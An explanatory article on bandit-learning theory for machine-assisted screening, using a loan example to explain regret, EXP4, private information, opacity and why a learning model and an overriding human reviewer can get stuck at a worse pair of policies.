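# Why machine-assisted screening is hard to learn when a human reviewer can override the machine

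## Screening decisions with a machine suggestion and a human reviewer

In machine-assisted screening, a computer model suggests accepting or rejecting each applicant, and a person makes the final decision. Banks use it for loans and universities use it for admissions. A familiar statistical question is how well the model predicts which applicants will turn out well. A less familiar one is how the model and the person can both improve while each is adjusting to the other. Work on this second question is mostly mathematical and uses a few terms of its own, which can be introduced with the example of one loan application.

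### A loan application

A self-employed electrician asks a bank for a loan of 10,000 euros. The bank's software uses her file (income, existing debts, payment history) to suggest either approving or refusing the loan. Her income has varied from month to month, and the software suggests refusing. A loan officer, the reviewer in this case, sees the suggestion. The officer has also interviewed her and has a letter from a building firm promising her two years of steady work. Neither the interview nor the letter is in the file. The officer approves the loan, which is an override because the decision differs from the suggestion.

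The bank later finds out how the loan went. The payoff is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the result was. In this example, a repaid loan counts as 1, a default counts as 0, and a refusal brings 0.7 on average because the bank then puts the money to some safer use. These figures are invented, but as in real lending, approving is worthwhile only if the chance of repayment is high enough, here above 70 percent.

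University admission is similar, but its payoff is less clearly defined. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2021–2022 admissions cycle at a highly selective US university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, which a model had computed from past admissions data. They also read essays and recommendation letters that the model did not capture, and the score alone did not decide any application. (The simple picture assumes a yes-or-no suggestion, so this case fits it only if someone sets a cutoff on the scale.) The university had several competing goals for the class, and Lee and colleagues stress that such decisions have no single correct answer. Anyone who applies the theory to admissions must therefore first choose a payoff, such as graduation, and the results then apply only to that payoff.

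Institutions keep the override largely because a reviewer can consider facts that nobody entered into the model, such as those in the building firm's letter. A reviewer may also catch an output that is plainly wrong, and somebody has to answer to the applicant for the decision.

The EU's AI Act also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The Commission's *Essential Services* guidance counts credit scoring for consumer loans as high-risk, and its *Education and vocational training* guidance does the same for systems that evaluate applications for admission. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duty applies to these uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products under EU safety law from 2 August 2028. European lenders will therefore not be able to simplify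 the learning problem by removing the override once the duty applies to them.

### Policies, and what each side cannot see

A machine policy is a fixed rule that turns the file into a suggestion. "Suggest approve if the credit score is above 650" is one machine policy, and the same rule with a cutoff of 700 is another. An override policy is a fixed rule that turns the suggestion and the reviewer's own information into a decision, for example "follow the suggestion, but approve anyone with a letter that promises steady work". The machine has N1 policies to choose from and the reviewer has N2.

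Both numbers can get large quickly. Suppose the only information the reviewer adds is whether there is a good letter. The reviewer then faces four situations (two possible suggestions, with or without a good letter) and can make either of two decisions in each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 override policies, including silly ones such as always doing the opposite of the suggestion. If the file contains ten yes-or-no facts, there are 1,024 kinds of file and 2¹⁰²⁴ conceivable machine policies, a number with 309 digits. A bank trains only a handful of models, and N1 is the number it trains.

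The university in the admissions study had two models, built in the same way from slightly different historical data. They performed about equally well overall, but put more than 70 percent of applicants in different score bands. Lee and colleagues chose at random which model's score the officers saw, across 19,545 applications. Showing the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission on average. How much the difference between two machine policies affects applicants therefore depends on the reviewers' override policy.

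The letter is an example of private information, meaning facts about the applicant that are available to either the machine or the reviewer, but not both. The machine can have private information too. The software may use years of payment records, while the officer sees only its one-word suggestion.

Another obstacle is opacity, which means that neither side knows what the other would have done in a different situation. The bank's records show that the officer approved the electrician's loan after the software suggested refusing it. This fits an officer who approves anyone with a good letter, but it fits equally well an officer who distrusts the software on self-employed applicants and reverses whatever it suggests. If the bank changes the software so that it suggests approving applicants like her, the first officer will continue to approve them and the second will start refusing them. The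 officer, in turn, sees the software's suggestion to refuse but doesn't know whether a slightly steadier income would have changed it. An officer can be opaque even when they read exactly the same file as the machine and so have no private information.

### Feedback and regret

After each decision, the bank sees only the payoff of that decision. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, calls this bandit feedback. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and learns what a machine pays only by playing it. With full feedback, the bank would also see the payoffs of the options it didn't choose, as an investor who buys one stock can still see how all the others did. If the loan officer approves the electrician, the bank finds out whether she repays, but not what the money would have earned elsewhere. If the officer refuses her, the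 bank never finds out whether she would have repaid, which also causes problems when it trains its next model.

Under bandit feedback a learner has to explore, which means sometimes using a policy that looks second best, because otherwise no evidence about it comes in. Exploring costs money. Regret measures that cost together with the cost of any wrong conclusions the learner draws along the way. Take the pair of machine policy and override policy that brings the highest average payoff, and imagine that the bank had used this pair from the first day. Regret is the total payoff lost by comparison over T decisions. If V* is the best pair's average payoff per decision, then

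R_T = T × V* − (total payoff collected over the T decisions).

If the best pair averages 0.80 per decision and the bank collects 7,600 over its first 10,000 decisions, the bank's regret is 8,000 − 7,600 = 400, or 0.04 per decision. Because luck affects any single run, the theory mostly deals with expected regret, the average over all possible runs.

Regret measures performance only against the available policies. A bank with two poor models, and officers who can only follow or ignore them, may have almost no regret and still lend badly.

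| Symbol | Meaning | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| T | number of decisions | applications the bank handles |
| K | number of possible actions, here 2 | approve, refuse |
| N1 | number of machine policies | candidate models with their cut-offs |
| N2 | number of override policies | rules the officer might use |
| R_T | regret over T decisions | payoff lost against the best pair |

The basic model simplifies the bank's situation by assuming that applications arrive one at a time, that the bank learns each payoff before the next application arrives, and that its decisions don't affect who applies later. Real loans take years to repay, so a bank will usually learn more slowly than the number of applications suggests.

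### What a worst-case bound promises

Most results about regret are worst-case bounds. An upper bound is a guarantee that a particular learning method keeps expected regret below some formula, no matter what the applicants are like or how well each policy does. A lower bound means that every learning method has expected regret above some formula on at least one problem. When the two formulas agree up to a constant factor, mathematicians know roughly how hard the hardest problem is, but the bank's problem may be easier.

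A rough calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a learner has two options whose average rewards differ by Δ. The error of an average over n trials shrinks like 1/√n, so telling the options apart takes about 1/Δ² trials. The learner loses Δ on each trial of the worse option, and so loses about 1/Δ in total while finding out which is better. The total loss also cannot exceed ΔT, the loss from using the worse option in all T trials.

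Now let T be 10,000. With a gap of 0.1, the learner loses about 10 in total, because it detects the gap early. With a gap of 0.001, it loses at most 10, because each mistake is so small. The loss is largest at a gap of about 0.01, which is hard to detect but still large enough to matter, and there it is about 100, or √T. A worst-case bound describes that middle gap. Slivkins does the full calculation, including the logarithmic factors omitted here, and distinguishes instance-independent bounds, which hold whatever the gaps are, from instance-dependent bounds, which improve as the gaps widen.

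An upper bound applies to the bank's own case if the model's assumptions hold there. A lower bound shows only that some problem is at least that hard, and the bank's may well be easier. Still, no method can be guaranteed to do better than the lower bound on every problem.

Many upper bounds on total regret after T applications have the form R_T ≤ C√T, where C depends on such things as the number of policies. Total regret may keep growing under such a bound, but average regret per application is at most C/√T, which goes to zero. If C = 10, the bound allows a total regret of 1,000 after 10,000 applications, or 0.1 per application. After a million applications it allows 10,000, or 0.01 per application. The bound is uninformative for the first 100 applications, because it allows an average regret of 1 or more and no decision can lose more than 1. If total regret grew in proportion to T, the average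 would never shrink, and it would be hard to say that the system was learning.

By the same formula, the bank needs T = (C/ε)² applications to bring the guaranteed average loss down to ε. Doubling C quadruples the number of applications needed, so that number depends heavily on whether N1 and N2 enter C directly or only through their logarithms.

### Predicting repayment and learning when to override

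A single learner can be trained to predict who will repay, using the bank's records of past loans. The accuracy of a forecast does not depend on who reads it, but the usefulness of a suggestion depends on what the reviewer does next.

Suppose that 60 percent of a group of self-employed applicants would repay and, for simplicity, that an interview shows without error which ones. The first machine policy suggests refusing all of them, and the second suggests approving all of them. The first is better as a prediction, since 60 percent is below the 70 percent repayment rate that makes a loan worthwhile. If the officer followed every suggestion, the first policy would bring 0.70 per applicant and the second 0.60. But suppose the officer uses the interview after only one kind of suggestion and follows the other kind. When the officer uses the interview, they approve the 60 percent who will repay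 and refuse the rest, for an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88.

| | Officer checks refusals, follows approvals | Officer checks approvals, follows refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Machine suggests refuse | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Machine suggests approve | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The bank should use the first machine policy if the officer checks refusals and the second if the officer checks approvals, even though the second is the worse predictor. More data on past repayment would not settle the choice, because the repayment rate is 60 percent in every cell of the table. The machine and the officer would have to use the payoffs to find a good combination of policies, and either might switch policies before they find one.

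Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (first version 2020), argued that machine-assisted decisions are better treated as a learning problem for two players, the machine and the human, who both want the final decision to be good. Researchers had usually described such decisions as a problem with a single decision maker. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that private information and opacity can each make the problem considerably harder, but that some assumptions about how the two players learn make it easier again. A bank or a university that wants both its software and its reviewers to improve needs to know how many applications it takes for the two to settle on a good pair of policies, and which ways of dividing the work reduce that number.

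## How much data one learner needs

A bank can keep the software and the loan officer from adjusting to each other by holding one of them fixed. It can freeze the software and let the officer learn when to override, or give the officer a fixed rule for overriding and let the software learn what to suggest. Either way, a single learner chooses among N policies under bandit feedback. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) presents an algorithm for this situation called EXP4, which learns from expert advice. An expert is anything that recommends an action, so a policy counts as one. Its performance guarantee requires no assumption about how the payoffs are generated, so it holds even if the applicants change from month to month.

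### A round of EXP4

EXP4 keeps a weight on each policy. The weights start out equal and always add up to 1. For each application, the learner does the following:

1. Work out what each policy recommends for this applicant.
2. Add up the weights of the policies that recommend approving. The total is the probability of approving, and the learner draws the decision at random with that probability.
3. Observe the payoff y of the decision.
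4. Estimate the payoff of both decisions. If the drawn decision had probability p, its estimate is 1 − (1 − y)/p. The estimate for the other decision is 1.
5. Multiply each policy's weight by e^(η × estimate), using the estimate for the decision that the policy recommended. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. The number η is the learning rate.

Step 4 gives a decision the learner didn't try an estimate of 1, the highest possible payoff. For a decision it did try, the estimate starts from 1 and subtracts the shortfall, the amount by which the payoff fell below 1. The learner sees a decision's shortfall only when it draws that decision, so it divides the shortfall by the probability of that draw. Suppose the learner approves with probability 0.5, and approving has a payoff of 0. The estimate for approving is 1 − 1/0.5 = −1 when the learner approves and 1 when it refuses. The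 average is 0, which is the true payoff.

Suppose the bank has frozen its software and the officer has four override policies, A to D, each with weight 0.25. For the first applicant, A and B recommend approving and C and D recommend refusing. The officer draws "approve", which had probability 0.5, and the applicant defaults, so the payoff is 0. The estimated payoffs are −1 for approving and 1 for refusing. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights of A and B become 0.25 × e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.226, and those of C and D become 0.25 × e^(0.1) ≈ 0.276. After rescaling so that all four weights sum to 1, they are about 0.225 and 0.275.

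Only B recommends refusing the second applicant, so a refusal has probability 0.225. Suppose the officer draws a refusal and the bank earns 0.7 by putting the money elsewhere. That is 0.3 short of 1, and dividing the shortfall by the probability of refusal gives 0.3/0.225 ≈ 1.33. The estimate for refusing is therefore about 1 − 1.33 = −0.33. This result separates A from B, which the first applicant's result could not do because A and B gave the same advice.

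| Override policy | First applicant | Weight afterwards | Second applicant | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | approve | 0.225 | approve | 0.232 |
| B | approve | 0.225 | refuse | 0.203 |
| C | refuse | 0.275 | approve | 0.283 |
| D | refuse | 0.275 | approve | 0.283 |

These steps follow a later version of EXP4, which Bordt and von Luxburg also use. The original, by Auer and colleagues, scored payoffs instead of shortfalls and made some decisions purely at random. It would have left all four weights unchanged after the first applicant's default.

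### Why the number of policies enters only through its logarithm

The officer tried one decision on the first applicant and learned something about all four policies. Lecture notes from the University of Washington make the same point with online advertisements. Two of four experts recommend one ad, and the other two recommend another. The learner follows one expert, and the user doesn't click. If the learner counts the failure against only that expert, it wastes information, because another expert recommended the same ad and would have failed too.

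The waste adds up when there are many policies. Eldowa, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Fixed Expert Advice*, compare the two approaches. A learner that treats every policy as a separate slot machine has a regret bound of about √(TN), whereas EXP4 has

R_T ≤ √(2TK ln N),

where K is the number of actions. The proof bounds the regret by a sum of two terms, (ln N)/η + ηTK/2.

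The first term arises because the learner starts without knowing which policy is best. The best policy begins with a weight of 1/N, which has to grow to nearly 1. Weights grow by multiplication, so the growth needed is ln N on a log scale, and going from 100 policies to 10,000 only doubles it. The second term comes from noise in the estimates, caused by dividing by small probabilities. Policies that recommend the same decision share one estimate, so this noise depends on the number of decisions, not the number of policies.

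A higher learning rate speeds up the climb but makes the weights vary more by chance. The sum of the two terms is smallest at η = √(2 ln N/(TK)), where it equals the bound above. For 10,000 applications, two actions and 100 policies, the best rate is about 0.021, and each term is about 215, for a total of about 430. A learner that kept the rate of 0.1 from the worked example would have a weaker guarantee of 46 + 1,000 = 1,046.

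### Freezing the software or the reviewer

If the software is fixed and the reviewer learns, the policies are the N2 override policies. With two possible decisions, K = 2 and the bound is √(4T ln N2). If the reviewer is fixed and the software learns, Bordt and von Luxburg give the corresponding bound √(4T ln N1). For 100 policies and 10,000 applications, either bound is about 429, or 0.043 per decision. In the earlier example of self-employed applicants, a badly matched pair of policies lost the bank at least 0.18 per applicant, so a guarantee of 0.043 would be useful.

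The software can learn this well without seeing the reviewer's private information because it treats its suggestion as its action and the reviewer's decision as a consequence of that action. If two machine policies both suggest refusing the electrician, an officer whose way of deciding doesn't change will treat her the same way under either policy, whatever is in her letter. The software can therefore use one outcome to score both policies, without knowing why the officer decided as they did.

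This works because there are only two suggestions. If the software shows a score from 1 to 10, as in the admissions study, K in the bound becomes 10 and the guarantee for 100 machine policies rises from 429 to about 960. In the extreme case, every machine policy sends the reviewer a different message, so an outcome under one policy may reveal nothing about the others. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that the worst-case regret is then at least of order √(T × N1), even if the reviewer never changes.

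The next table shows how slowly the bound grows for yes-or-no suggestions. The first and last rows use the earlier counts of 16 override policies and 2¹⁰²⁴ machine policies.

| Number of policies | EXP4 bound for 10,000 applications | Bound per decision | √(TN), each policy tried separately | Applications needed for an average loss of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 333 | 0.033 | 400 | about 4,400 |
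| 100 | 429 | 0.043 | 1,000 | about 7,400 |
| 10,000 | 607 | 0.061 | 10,000 (no guarantee) | about 14,700 |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ | 5,328 | 0.533 | no guarantee | about 1.1 million |

A bank could not run EXP4 on the last row because it would have to store a weight for each policy. The bounds cover only the number of applications, not computing time or human limits. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that no person could carry out these updates correctly. When the reviewer is the learner, the figures therefore assume perfect calculation, and real officers may need far more cases.

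Holding one side's policy fixed can also make the best pair of policies impossible to reach. If the bank tells its officers to follow every suggestion, the software can learn to earn 0.70 per self-employed applicant, but not the 0.88 that would be possible if officers used the interview.

### How far the real loss may be from 429

*A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (Chase, Ito and Mehalel, 2025) proves that no algorithm can guarantee regret of smaller order than √(TK ln(N/K)) over T rounds with K actions and N policies. An algorithm from 2014 already achieved that order, so the growth rate of the worst case is now settled. For two actions and 100 policies, replacing ln N by ln(N/K) lowers the bound by only 8 percent.

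The proof uses hard problems in which nearly all the policies guess at random and one is right slightly more often. The good policy is difficult to spot because some of the others get lucky. If 100 policies each toss a coin for 10,000 applications, the luckiest will typically be right about 5,125 times. With 10,000 such policies, the luckiest will be right about 5,190 times. Adding policies makes the search only slightly harder, which is why the amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of policies.

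The constant in Chase and colleagues' proof is 1/100,000, so the proof shows how regret grows but gives almost no information about its size. They also let an adversary choose the advice and outcomes in response to the learner's past decisions, which is harsher than a normal stream of loan applicants. They conjecture that the same bound holds when the adversary must choose everything in advance.

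The bank will do better if its policies often agree. *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound that replaces the number of actions with a measure of how much the policies disagree on each application. That bound has a constant of about 100, but the saving can be derived directly for yes-or-no recommendations. When all policies recommend the same decision, the learner takes it, loses nothing compared with the best policy, and leaves the weights unchanged, so only the other applications count towards T. If 100 policies are unanimous on 8,000 of the 10,000 applicants, the bound falls from 429 to √(4 × 2,000 × ln 100) ≈ 192, provided that the learner sets its learning rate for 2,000 applications. An application counts if even one policy disagrees, however, so a bank gains little if it includes a few models that often differ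 from the rest.

Having one policy that is clearly best also helps, at least in the long run. *Information Capacity Regret Bounds for Bandits with Mediator Feedback* (2024) cites a bound of order K ln T ln N/Δ for a stable stream of cases, where Δ is the gap in average payoff between the best policy and the next best. With 100 policies and a gap of 0.1, and leaving out the unknown constant, this bound is about 850 for 10,000 applications, higher than the worst-case bound of 429. For a million applications it is about 1,270, compared with about 4,290 for the worst-case bound. A lender with a few thousand cases a year should therefore plan with the worst-case figure even if it expects one of its models to be clearly best.

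All these figures are for expected regret, which is an average over possible runs, but a bank gets only one run. Neu's *Explore no more* (2015) gives a regret bound for a variant of EXP4 that holds with any chosen probability. With 100 policies, 10,000 applications and 95 percent confidence, the bound is about 1,206, or 0.12 per decision. A manager who has to promise a result for a single run therefore needs a much larger margin than the expected figures suggest.

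### Two learners who share everything

Suppose now that the software and the officer both learn, but hide nothing from each other. Both see the credit file and the letter, and each knows all the policies that the other might use. Bordt and von Luxburg use this case as a baseline and prove that expected regret can be kept to

√(2TK ln(N1 × N2)).

A learner can treat each pair of a machine policy and an override policy as one policy, because together they turn the facts about an applicant into a decision. With 100 policies on each side, there are 10,000 pairs. EXP4 can run on these pairs, and its regret bound for 10,000 applications is 607 (shown in the table), or 0.061 per decision.

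The simplest way to do this is for the officer to ignore the suggestions and run EXP4 alone. But the officer and the software can also divide the work, as they would in a real bank. In the earlier example, the software suggests either refusing or approving all self-employed applicants, and the officer checks either only refusals or only approvals. These options form four pairs, which start with a weight of 0.25 each.

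Suppose an applicant's interview shows that she would repay. Three of the four pairs lead to approval, and the fourth, which suggests refusal and follows that suggestion, turns her down. The software first draws a suggestion, "refuse" or "approve", each with probability 0.5. If it draws "approve", the officer approves her under either override policy. If it draws "refuse", the officer considers only the two pairs that contain this suggestion and approves her with probability 0.5. Her overall chance of approval is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, the same as if a single learner had drawn from the four pairs.

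Both partners can then score every pair. If they refuse her and earn 0.7, the estimate for refusing is 1 − 0.3/0.25 = −0.2. The pair that led to refusal loses weight and the other three gain. The software can calculate this because it has access to the interview and can determine what the officer would have done after the other suggestion.

Since ln(N1 × N2) = ln N1 + ln N2, the number of applications the pair needs for a given average loss is the sum of what each learner would need with a fixed partner. For an average loss of 0.05 and 100 policies on each side, each learner would need about 7,400 applications, and the pair needs roughly 14,700. Having two learners therefore doesn't in itself make the problem hard. A bank whose software could read the letter and predict the officer's response to either suggestion would need only about twice as much data as a bank that kept one side's policy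 fixed.

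## Why learning becomes harder when the reviewer is learning too

A bank's model works only from the file. It doesn't read every letter, and it can't predict every officer's decisions, since nobody has written down how officers make them. If an officer also changes how they decide from month to month, the bank can no longer use the guarantees for a single learner to judge how well the model and the officer will do together.

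### What each side can and cannot reconstruct

Bordt and von Luxburg describe the process as five steps that repeat for each applicant:

1. The machine sees its information x about the applicant, such as the credit file.
2. The machine chooses one of its policies, f, and sends the suggestion r = f(x).
3. The reviewer sees r and their own information z, such as the interview and the letter.
4. The reviewer chooses an override policy, g, and makes the decision a = g(r, z).
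5. Both sides see the decision a and the payoff y.

Each side knows only its own list of policies. After the electrician has repaid her loan, they hold these records:

| | Machine's record | Officer's record |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | credit file | interview and letter |
| Suggestion | refuse | refuse |
| Decision | approve | approve |
| Payoff | 1 | 1 |
| Missing | what the officer would have done after "approve" | what the other machine policies would have suggested |

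The machine can fill the gap in its record by suggesting "approve" for similar applicants and averaging the results, as long as the officer never changes. If the officer is learning, last year's averages are out of date because the officer has changed since then.

The officer lacks different information. They know what they would have done with this applicant after either suggestion, because they know their own rules, but they don't know which suggestion the other models would have made. A refusal is weak evidence against an applicant if it comes from a strict model, which refuses many good ones, and a serious warning if it comes from a lenient model, but the officer sees the word "refuse" in both cases.

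The machine and the reviewer can no longer use each outcome to score every pair of policies, as they could when they shared everything. *Decentralized Cooperative Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Information Structure* (Kao, Wei and Subramanian, 2021) studies a leader who acts first and a follower who responds, with one reward for both. If the leader doesn't see the response, it can't tell from a low reward whether its own action was bad or the follower responded badly to a good one.

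### Two stable pairs, one better than the other

The gaps matter because, as with the self-employed applicants, the best choice for each side depends on the other. Suppose the bank has a strict model, which suggests approving only very safe applicants, and a lenient one, which suggests approving most. The officer can override only refusals, rescuing good applicants whom the software turned down, or override only approvals, stopping bad ones whom it let through. The average payoffs, invented for this example, are:

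| | Officer overrides only refusals | Officer overrides only approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Strict model | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Lenient model | 0.66 | 0.85 |

The bank starts with a strict model and an officer who overrides only refusals, and earns an average of 0.80 per applicant. If only the model changes, becoming lenient, the average falls to 0.66 because nobody checks the extra approvals. If only the officer changes, checking approvals instead of refusals, it falls to 0.65 because nobody reverses the model's refusals of good applicants. Neither side gains by changing alone, so the starting arrangement is a Nash equilibrium. If both changed, however, the bank would earn 0.85.

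If neither the software nor the officer changes course, the bank loses 0.05 per application, or 500 over 10,000 applications, and the average loss never shrinks. Neither side's comparison of its own options would reveal this loss, because each option chosen is the best one given what the other side did. The bank has earned 8,000. The lenient model would have earned only 6,600 with the officer's override policy unchanged, and the other override policy would have earned 6,500 with the software's model unchanged.

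This is also why it isn't enough for both sides to run EXP4. Its guarantee holds however the payoffs arise, so it still applies when the partner keeps changing. But the guarantee compares the software only with other machine policies while holding the officer's actual actions fixed, so it doesn't account for what the officer might have done if the software had been different. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, makes the related point that the common practice of treating other learners as part of the environment is correct only while those learners aren't changing, and so fails when everyone is learning at once.

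A little exploration may not help. Suppose each side tries its other policy on a random 10 percent of applications. When the software tries the lenient model, the officer is usually still checking refusals, so the lenient model averages 0.9 × 0.66 + 0.1 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68. The strict model averages about 0.79. These results lead the software to stay strict, and the officer's experiments likewise favor continuing to check refusals. The two sides try the better pair together on only about 1 percent of applications, and neither can identify which ones. The lenient model would average higher than the strict one only if the officer checked approvals at least 41 percent of the time.

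The starting point therefore matters a lot. If both sides began by choosing at random, the lenient model would average 0.755 against 0.725 for the strict one, and the officer would also do slightly better by checking approvals, so both would drift towards the better pair. A bank that has used strict software for years, with officers who are used to rescuing applicants, starts from the worse pair.

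Changing quickly can be worse than not changing. Suppose the software is strict, the officer checks approvals, and once a month each switches to whatever would have worked best against the other's last policy. The software becomes lenient and the officer starts checking refusals, so their policies still don't match. The next month they both switch back. Their results alternate between 0.65 and 0.66 forever, although they would reach a good pair if either waited while the other switched.

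In the payoff table, the strict model is 0.14 better than the lenient one with one kind of officer and 0.20 worse with the other. This violates policy space independence, the condition that the difference between the two models doesn't depend on the override policy. Plain prediction doesn't have this problem, because the bank can score both models on the same past loans and the result holds whoever reads the forecasts.

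The same trap appears in the climbing game, a test for artificial agents that Claus and Boutilier proposed in 1998. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) gives its payoffs. Two players each choose one of three actions, and the best pair of actions pays 11. But if only one player chooses their part of that pair, the payoff can be −30. Against a partner who chooses at random, a player's part in the best pair averages about −6.3, while a safer action averages about 3.7. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports 50 runs of the game with each of two training methods, and both methods settled on a worse pair. One method used a central evaluator that saw both players' actions during training, but this didn't help because each player still had to choose an action alone.

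### Testing the pairs one by one

With only four pairs, the bank can test them all. As a rough rule, detecting a gap of Δ takes about 1/Δ² trials, so telling 0.80 from 0.85 takes about 400 applications per pair. Testing all four would add about 400 × (0.05 + 0.20 + 0.19) = 176 in regret, much less than the 500 the bank would accumulate over 10,000 applications by keeping its current pair.

The two sides don't have to communicate while they test. In Bordt and von Luxburg's scheme, they number their policies beforehand and agree on a testing schedule in which the next pair depends only on past payoffs. Since both have seen those payoffs, they both know which pair comes next. This works despite private information and opacity, and it keeps regret to the order of √(T × N1 × N2).

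The number of applications needed for learning grows with N1 × N2, the number of policy pairs. With 100 policies on each side there are 10,000 pairs, and getting the average loss down to 0.05 takes about 4 million applications, compared with 14,700 when the two sides share everything. The 4 million figure leaves out a constant, which is 25 in the proved bound and multiplies the number of applications by 625.

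Other methods for cooperating learners have some advantages, but they need conditions that a bank may not have. Kao and colleagues let the follower run an ordinary learning algorithm for each of the leader's actions. The leader explores for longer than it would alone, which gives the follower time to find the best response to an action before the leader abandons it. If the leader has A actions and the follower has B, regret is of order √(ABT), apart from logarithmic factors. But the follower has to see which action the leader took, and a loan officer sees only a suggestion, which may have come from any of several models.

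*Partner-Aware Algorithms in Decentralized Cooperative Bandit Teams* (Bıyık, Lalitha and colleagues, 2021) studies two players who act at the same time, see each other's past actions and may miss some of the rewards. Simple extensions of single-learner methods failed to keep regret growing only logarithmically. Regret did grow only logarithmically when one player led by playing each chosen action twice in a row and the other predicted that the leader would repeat its last action, which was right at least half the time. But these players choose from a short list of actions that both can see. Screening also involves applicants with files and letters, so watching an officer approve one applicant doesn't reveal the officer's rule.

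### A proved lower bound with a reviewer who never changes

Theorem 3 of Bordt and von Luxburg, the source of the √(T × N1) bound mentioned earlier, shows that hidden reactions can make learning slow even without a moving partner. The reviewer has a single fixed policy, so N2 = 1, and only two decisions are possible. The machine may send any kind of message, such as a score, a highlighted image or a written summary. Then there is a constant c > 0, the same for all T and N1, such that worst-case regret satisfies

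R_T ≥ c√(T × N1).

When the reviewer is learning too, the machine can, in the worst case, do no better than try its policies one at a time. The difficulty of learning therefore no longer grows only logarithmically with the number of machine policies.

Both proofs start from N1 slot machines. Each pays 1 with its own unknown probability and otherwise pays 0. Suppose one pays with probability ½ + ε and the rest with probability ½. Recognising the good one takes about 1/ε² tries per slot machine, or about N1/ε² in total. A gambler with fewer tries can do little better than guess, and loses about ε per try. With ε = √(N1/T), the total loss over T tries is about √(T × N1). Slivkins gives the full argument. The remaining step is to construct a screening problem in which choosing a machine policy amounts to choosing a slot machine.

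**Private information alone.** Suppose the software has five policies. Policy 1 always sends message 1, policy 2 always sends message 2, and so on, whatever is in the file. For each applicant, the reviewer has a private list of five zeros and ones, the results that the five slot machines would give in that round. The reviewer approves if the entry for the message they received is 1 and refuses if it is 0. The reward is always 1 for approving and 0 for refusing.

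Suppose the list for one applicant is 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. If the software sends message 3, the reviewer finds a 1 and approves, and the payoff is 1. Message 4 would have led to a refusal and a payoff of 0, but the software cannot find this out, even if it knows the reviewer's full rule, because it cannot see the list. It receives the same payoff as it would from slot machine 3 and learns nothing about the other four. No method can learn faster here than the known limit for slot machines, because it would then beat that limit on slot machines too.

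In a bank, the five messages might be five styles of written summary. The style that leads the officer to the right decision could depend on what the applicant said in the interview.

**Opacity alone.** Now both sides see the same file, and there is no letter or interview. The reviewer's rule includes a large table with a row for every possible kind of file. Each row has five entries, each a zero or a one. The reviewer looks up the entry for the file and the message, then decides as before. The software doesn't have access to the table, so it again learns only one of the five entries.

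If the same kind of file came up twice, the software could remember what worked the first time. The proof prevents this by using so many kinds of file that a repeat is very unlikely. With 10,000 applicants and five billion equally likely kinds, the chance of any repeat is about 1 percent. Bordt and von Luxburg fill the table at random, drawing each row like a round of slot machine results. Averaged over all such tables, the software's regret equals that of a slot machine player, so at least one fixed table must be that hard.

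This reviewer is an extreme case because their reaction to one file gives no clue to their reaction to a similar one, however many decisions the software observes. A real officer who trusts summaries that mention steady work will probably trust them for the next applicant too, and software can learn that pattern. The theorem shows that fast learning requires assuming some pattern of this kind, but not that real officers are as erratic as this reviewer.

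### Why the proofs don't cover yes-or-no suggestions

Both proofs need as many possible messages as machine policies, so that no two policies ever send the same message. With yes-or-no suggestions, many policies share a message, and EXP4 uses this to keep regret below √(4T ln N1) when the reviewer is fixed. Theorem 3 is therefore false for yes-or-no suggestions with a fixed reviewer. This does not settle the case where the reviewer is also learning, for which Bordt and von Luxburg offer a conjecture.

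The theorem also doesn't conflict with the growth rate that Chase and colleagues proved for a single learner. For the software, K in that rate is the number of messages, which here equals the number of policies.

The next table gives the number of applications needed for an average loss of 0.05 with a fixed reviewer. The last column comes from √(T × N1) without the unknown constant, so only its growth is meaningful.

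| Machine policies | Yes-or-no suggestions (EXP4 guarantee) | A different message for every policy (worst case) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4,400 | 6,400 |
| 100 | 7,400 | 40,000 |
| 10,000 | 14,700 | 4,000,000 |

Going from 100 to 10,000 policies doubles the first figure and multiplies the second by 100. A bank whose models send free-text explanations gives the officer more information, but it may no longer be able to judge many models from one outcome.

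Richer messages can slow down the reviewer's learning too. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a person learning to combine a fixed machine's confidence with their own. If the person has H levels of confidence and the machine has B, worst-case regret over T decisions is at least of order √(H × B × T), even when the person always finds out afterwards which decision was right. An officer with five levels of confidence has 50 combinations to learn about if the machine gives a score from 1 to 10, but only ten if it gives a yes-or-no suggestion.

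That study also considered the case where the chance of repayment never falls when either the officer or the machine becomes more confident. The officer then needs only one cutoff on the machine's score for each of their own five levels, and the regret bound no longer depends on B. On data from two experiments with people, a learner that assumed this pattern could do better than one that didn't, even where the pattern held only roughly. Lenders would have to adapt the result, though, because they don't find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

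### Secret signals and coordination without them

Two learners who can see each other's choices could use them as a code. Suppose the officer's only extra information is whether there is a good letter, so that the override policy consists of four decisions. If the officer and the software's designers had agreed on an order beforehand, the officer could communicate the whole policy through the decisions on the next four applicants, for example by approving the first, refusing the next two and approving the fourth. This would add at most 4 to the regret. The software still wouldn't have access to the letters, but the officer's policy would no longer be opaque to it.

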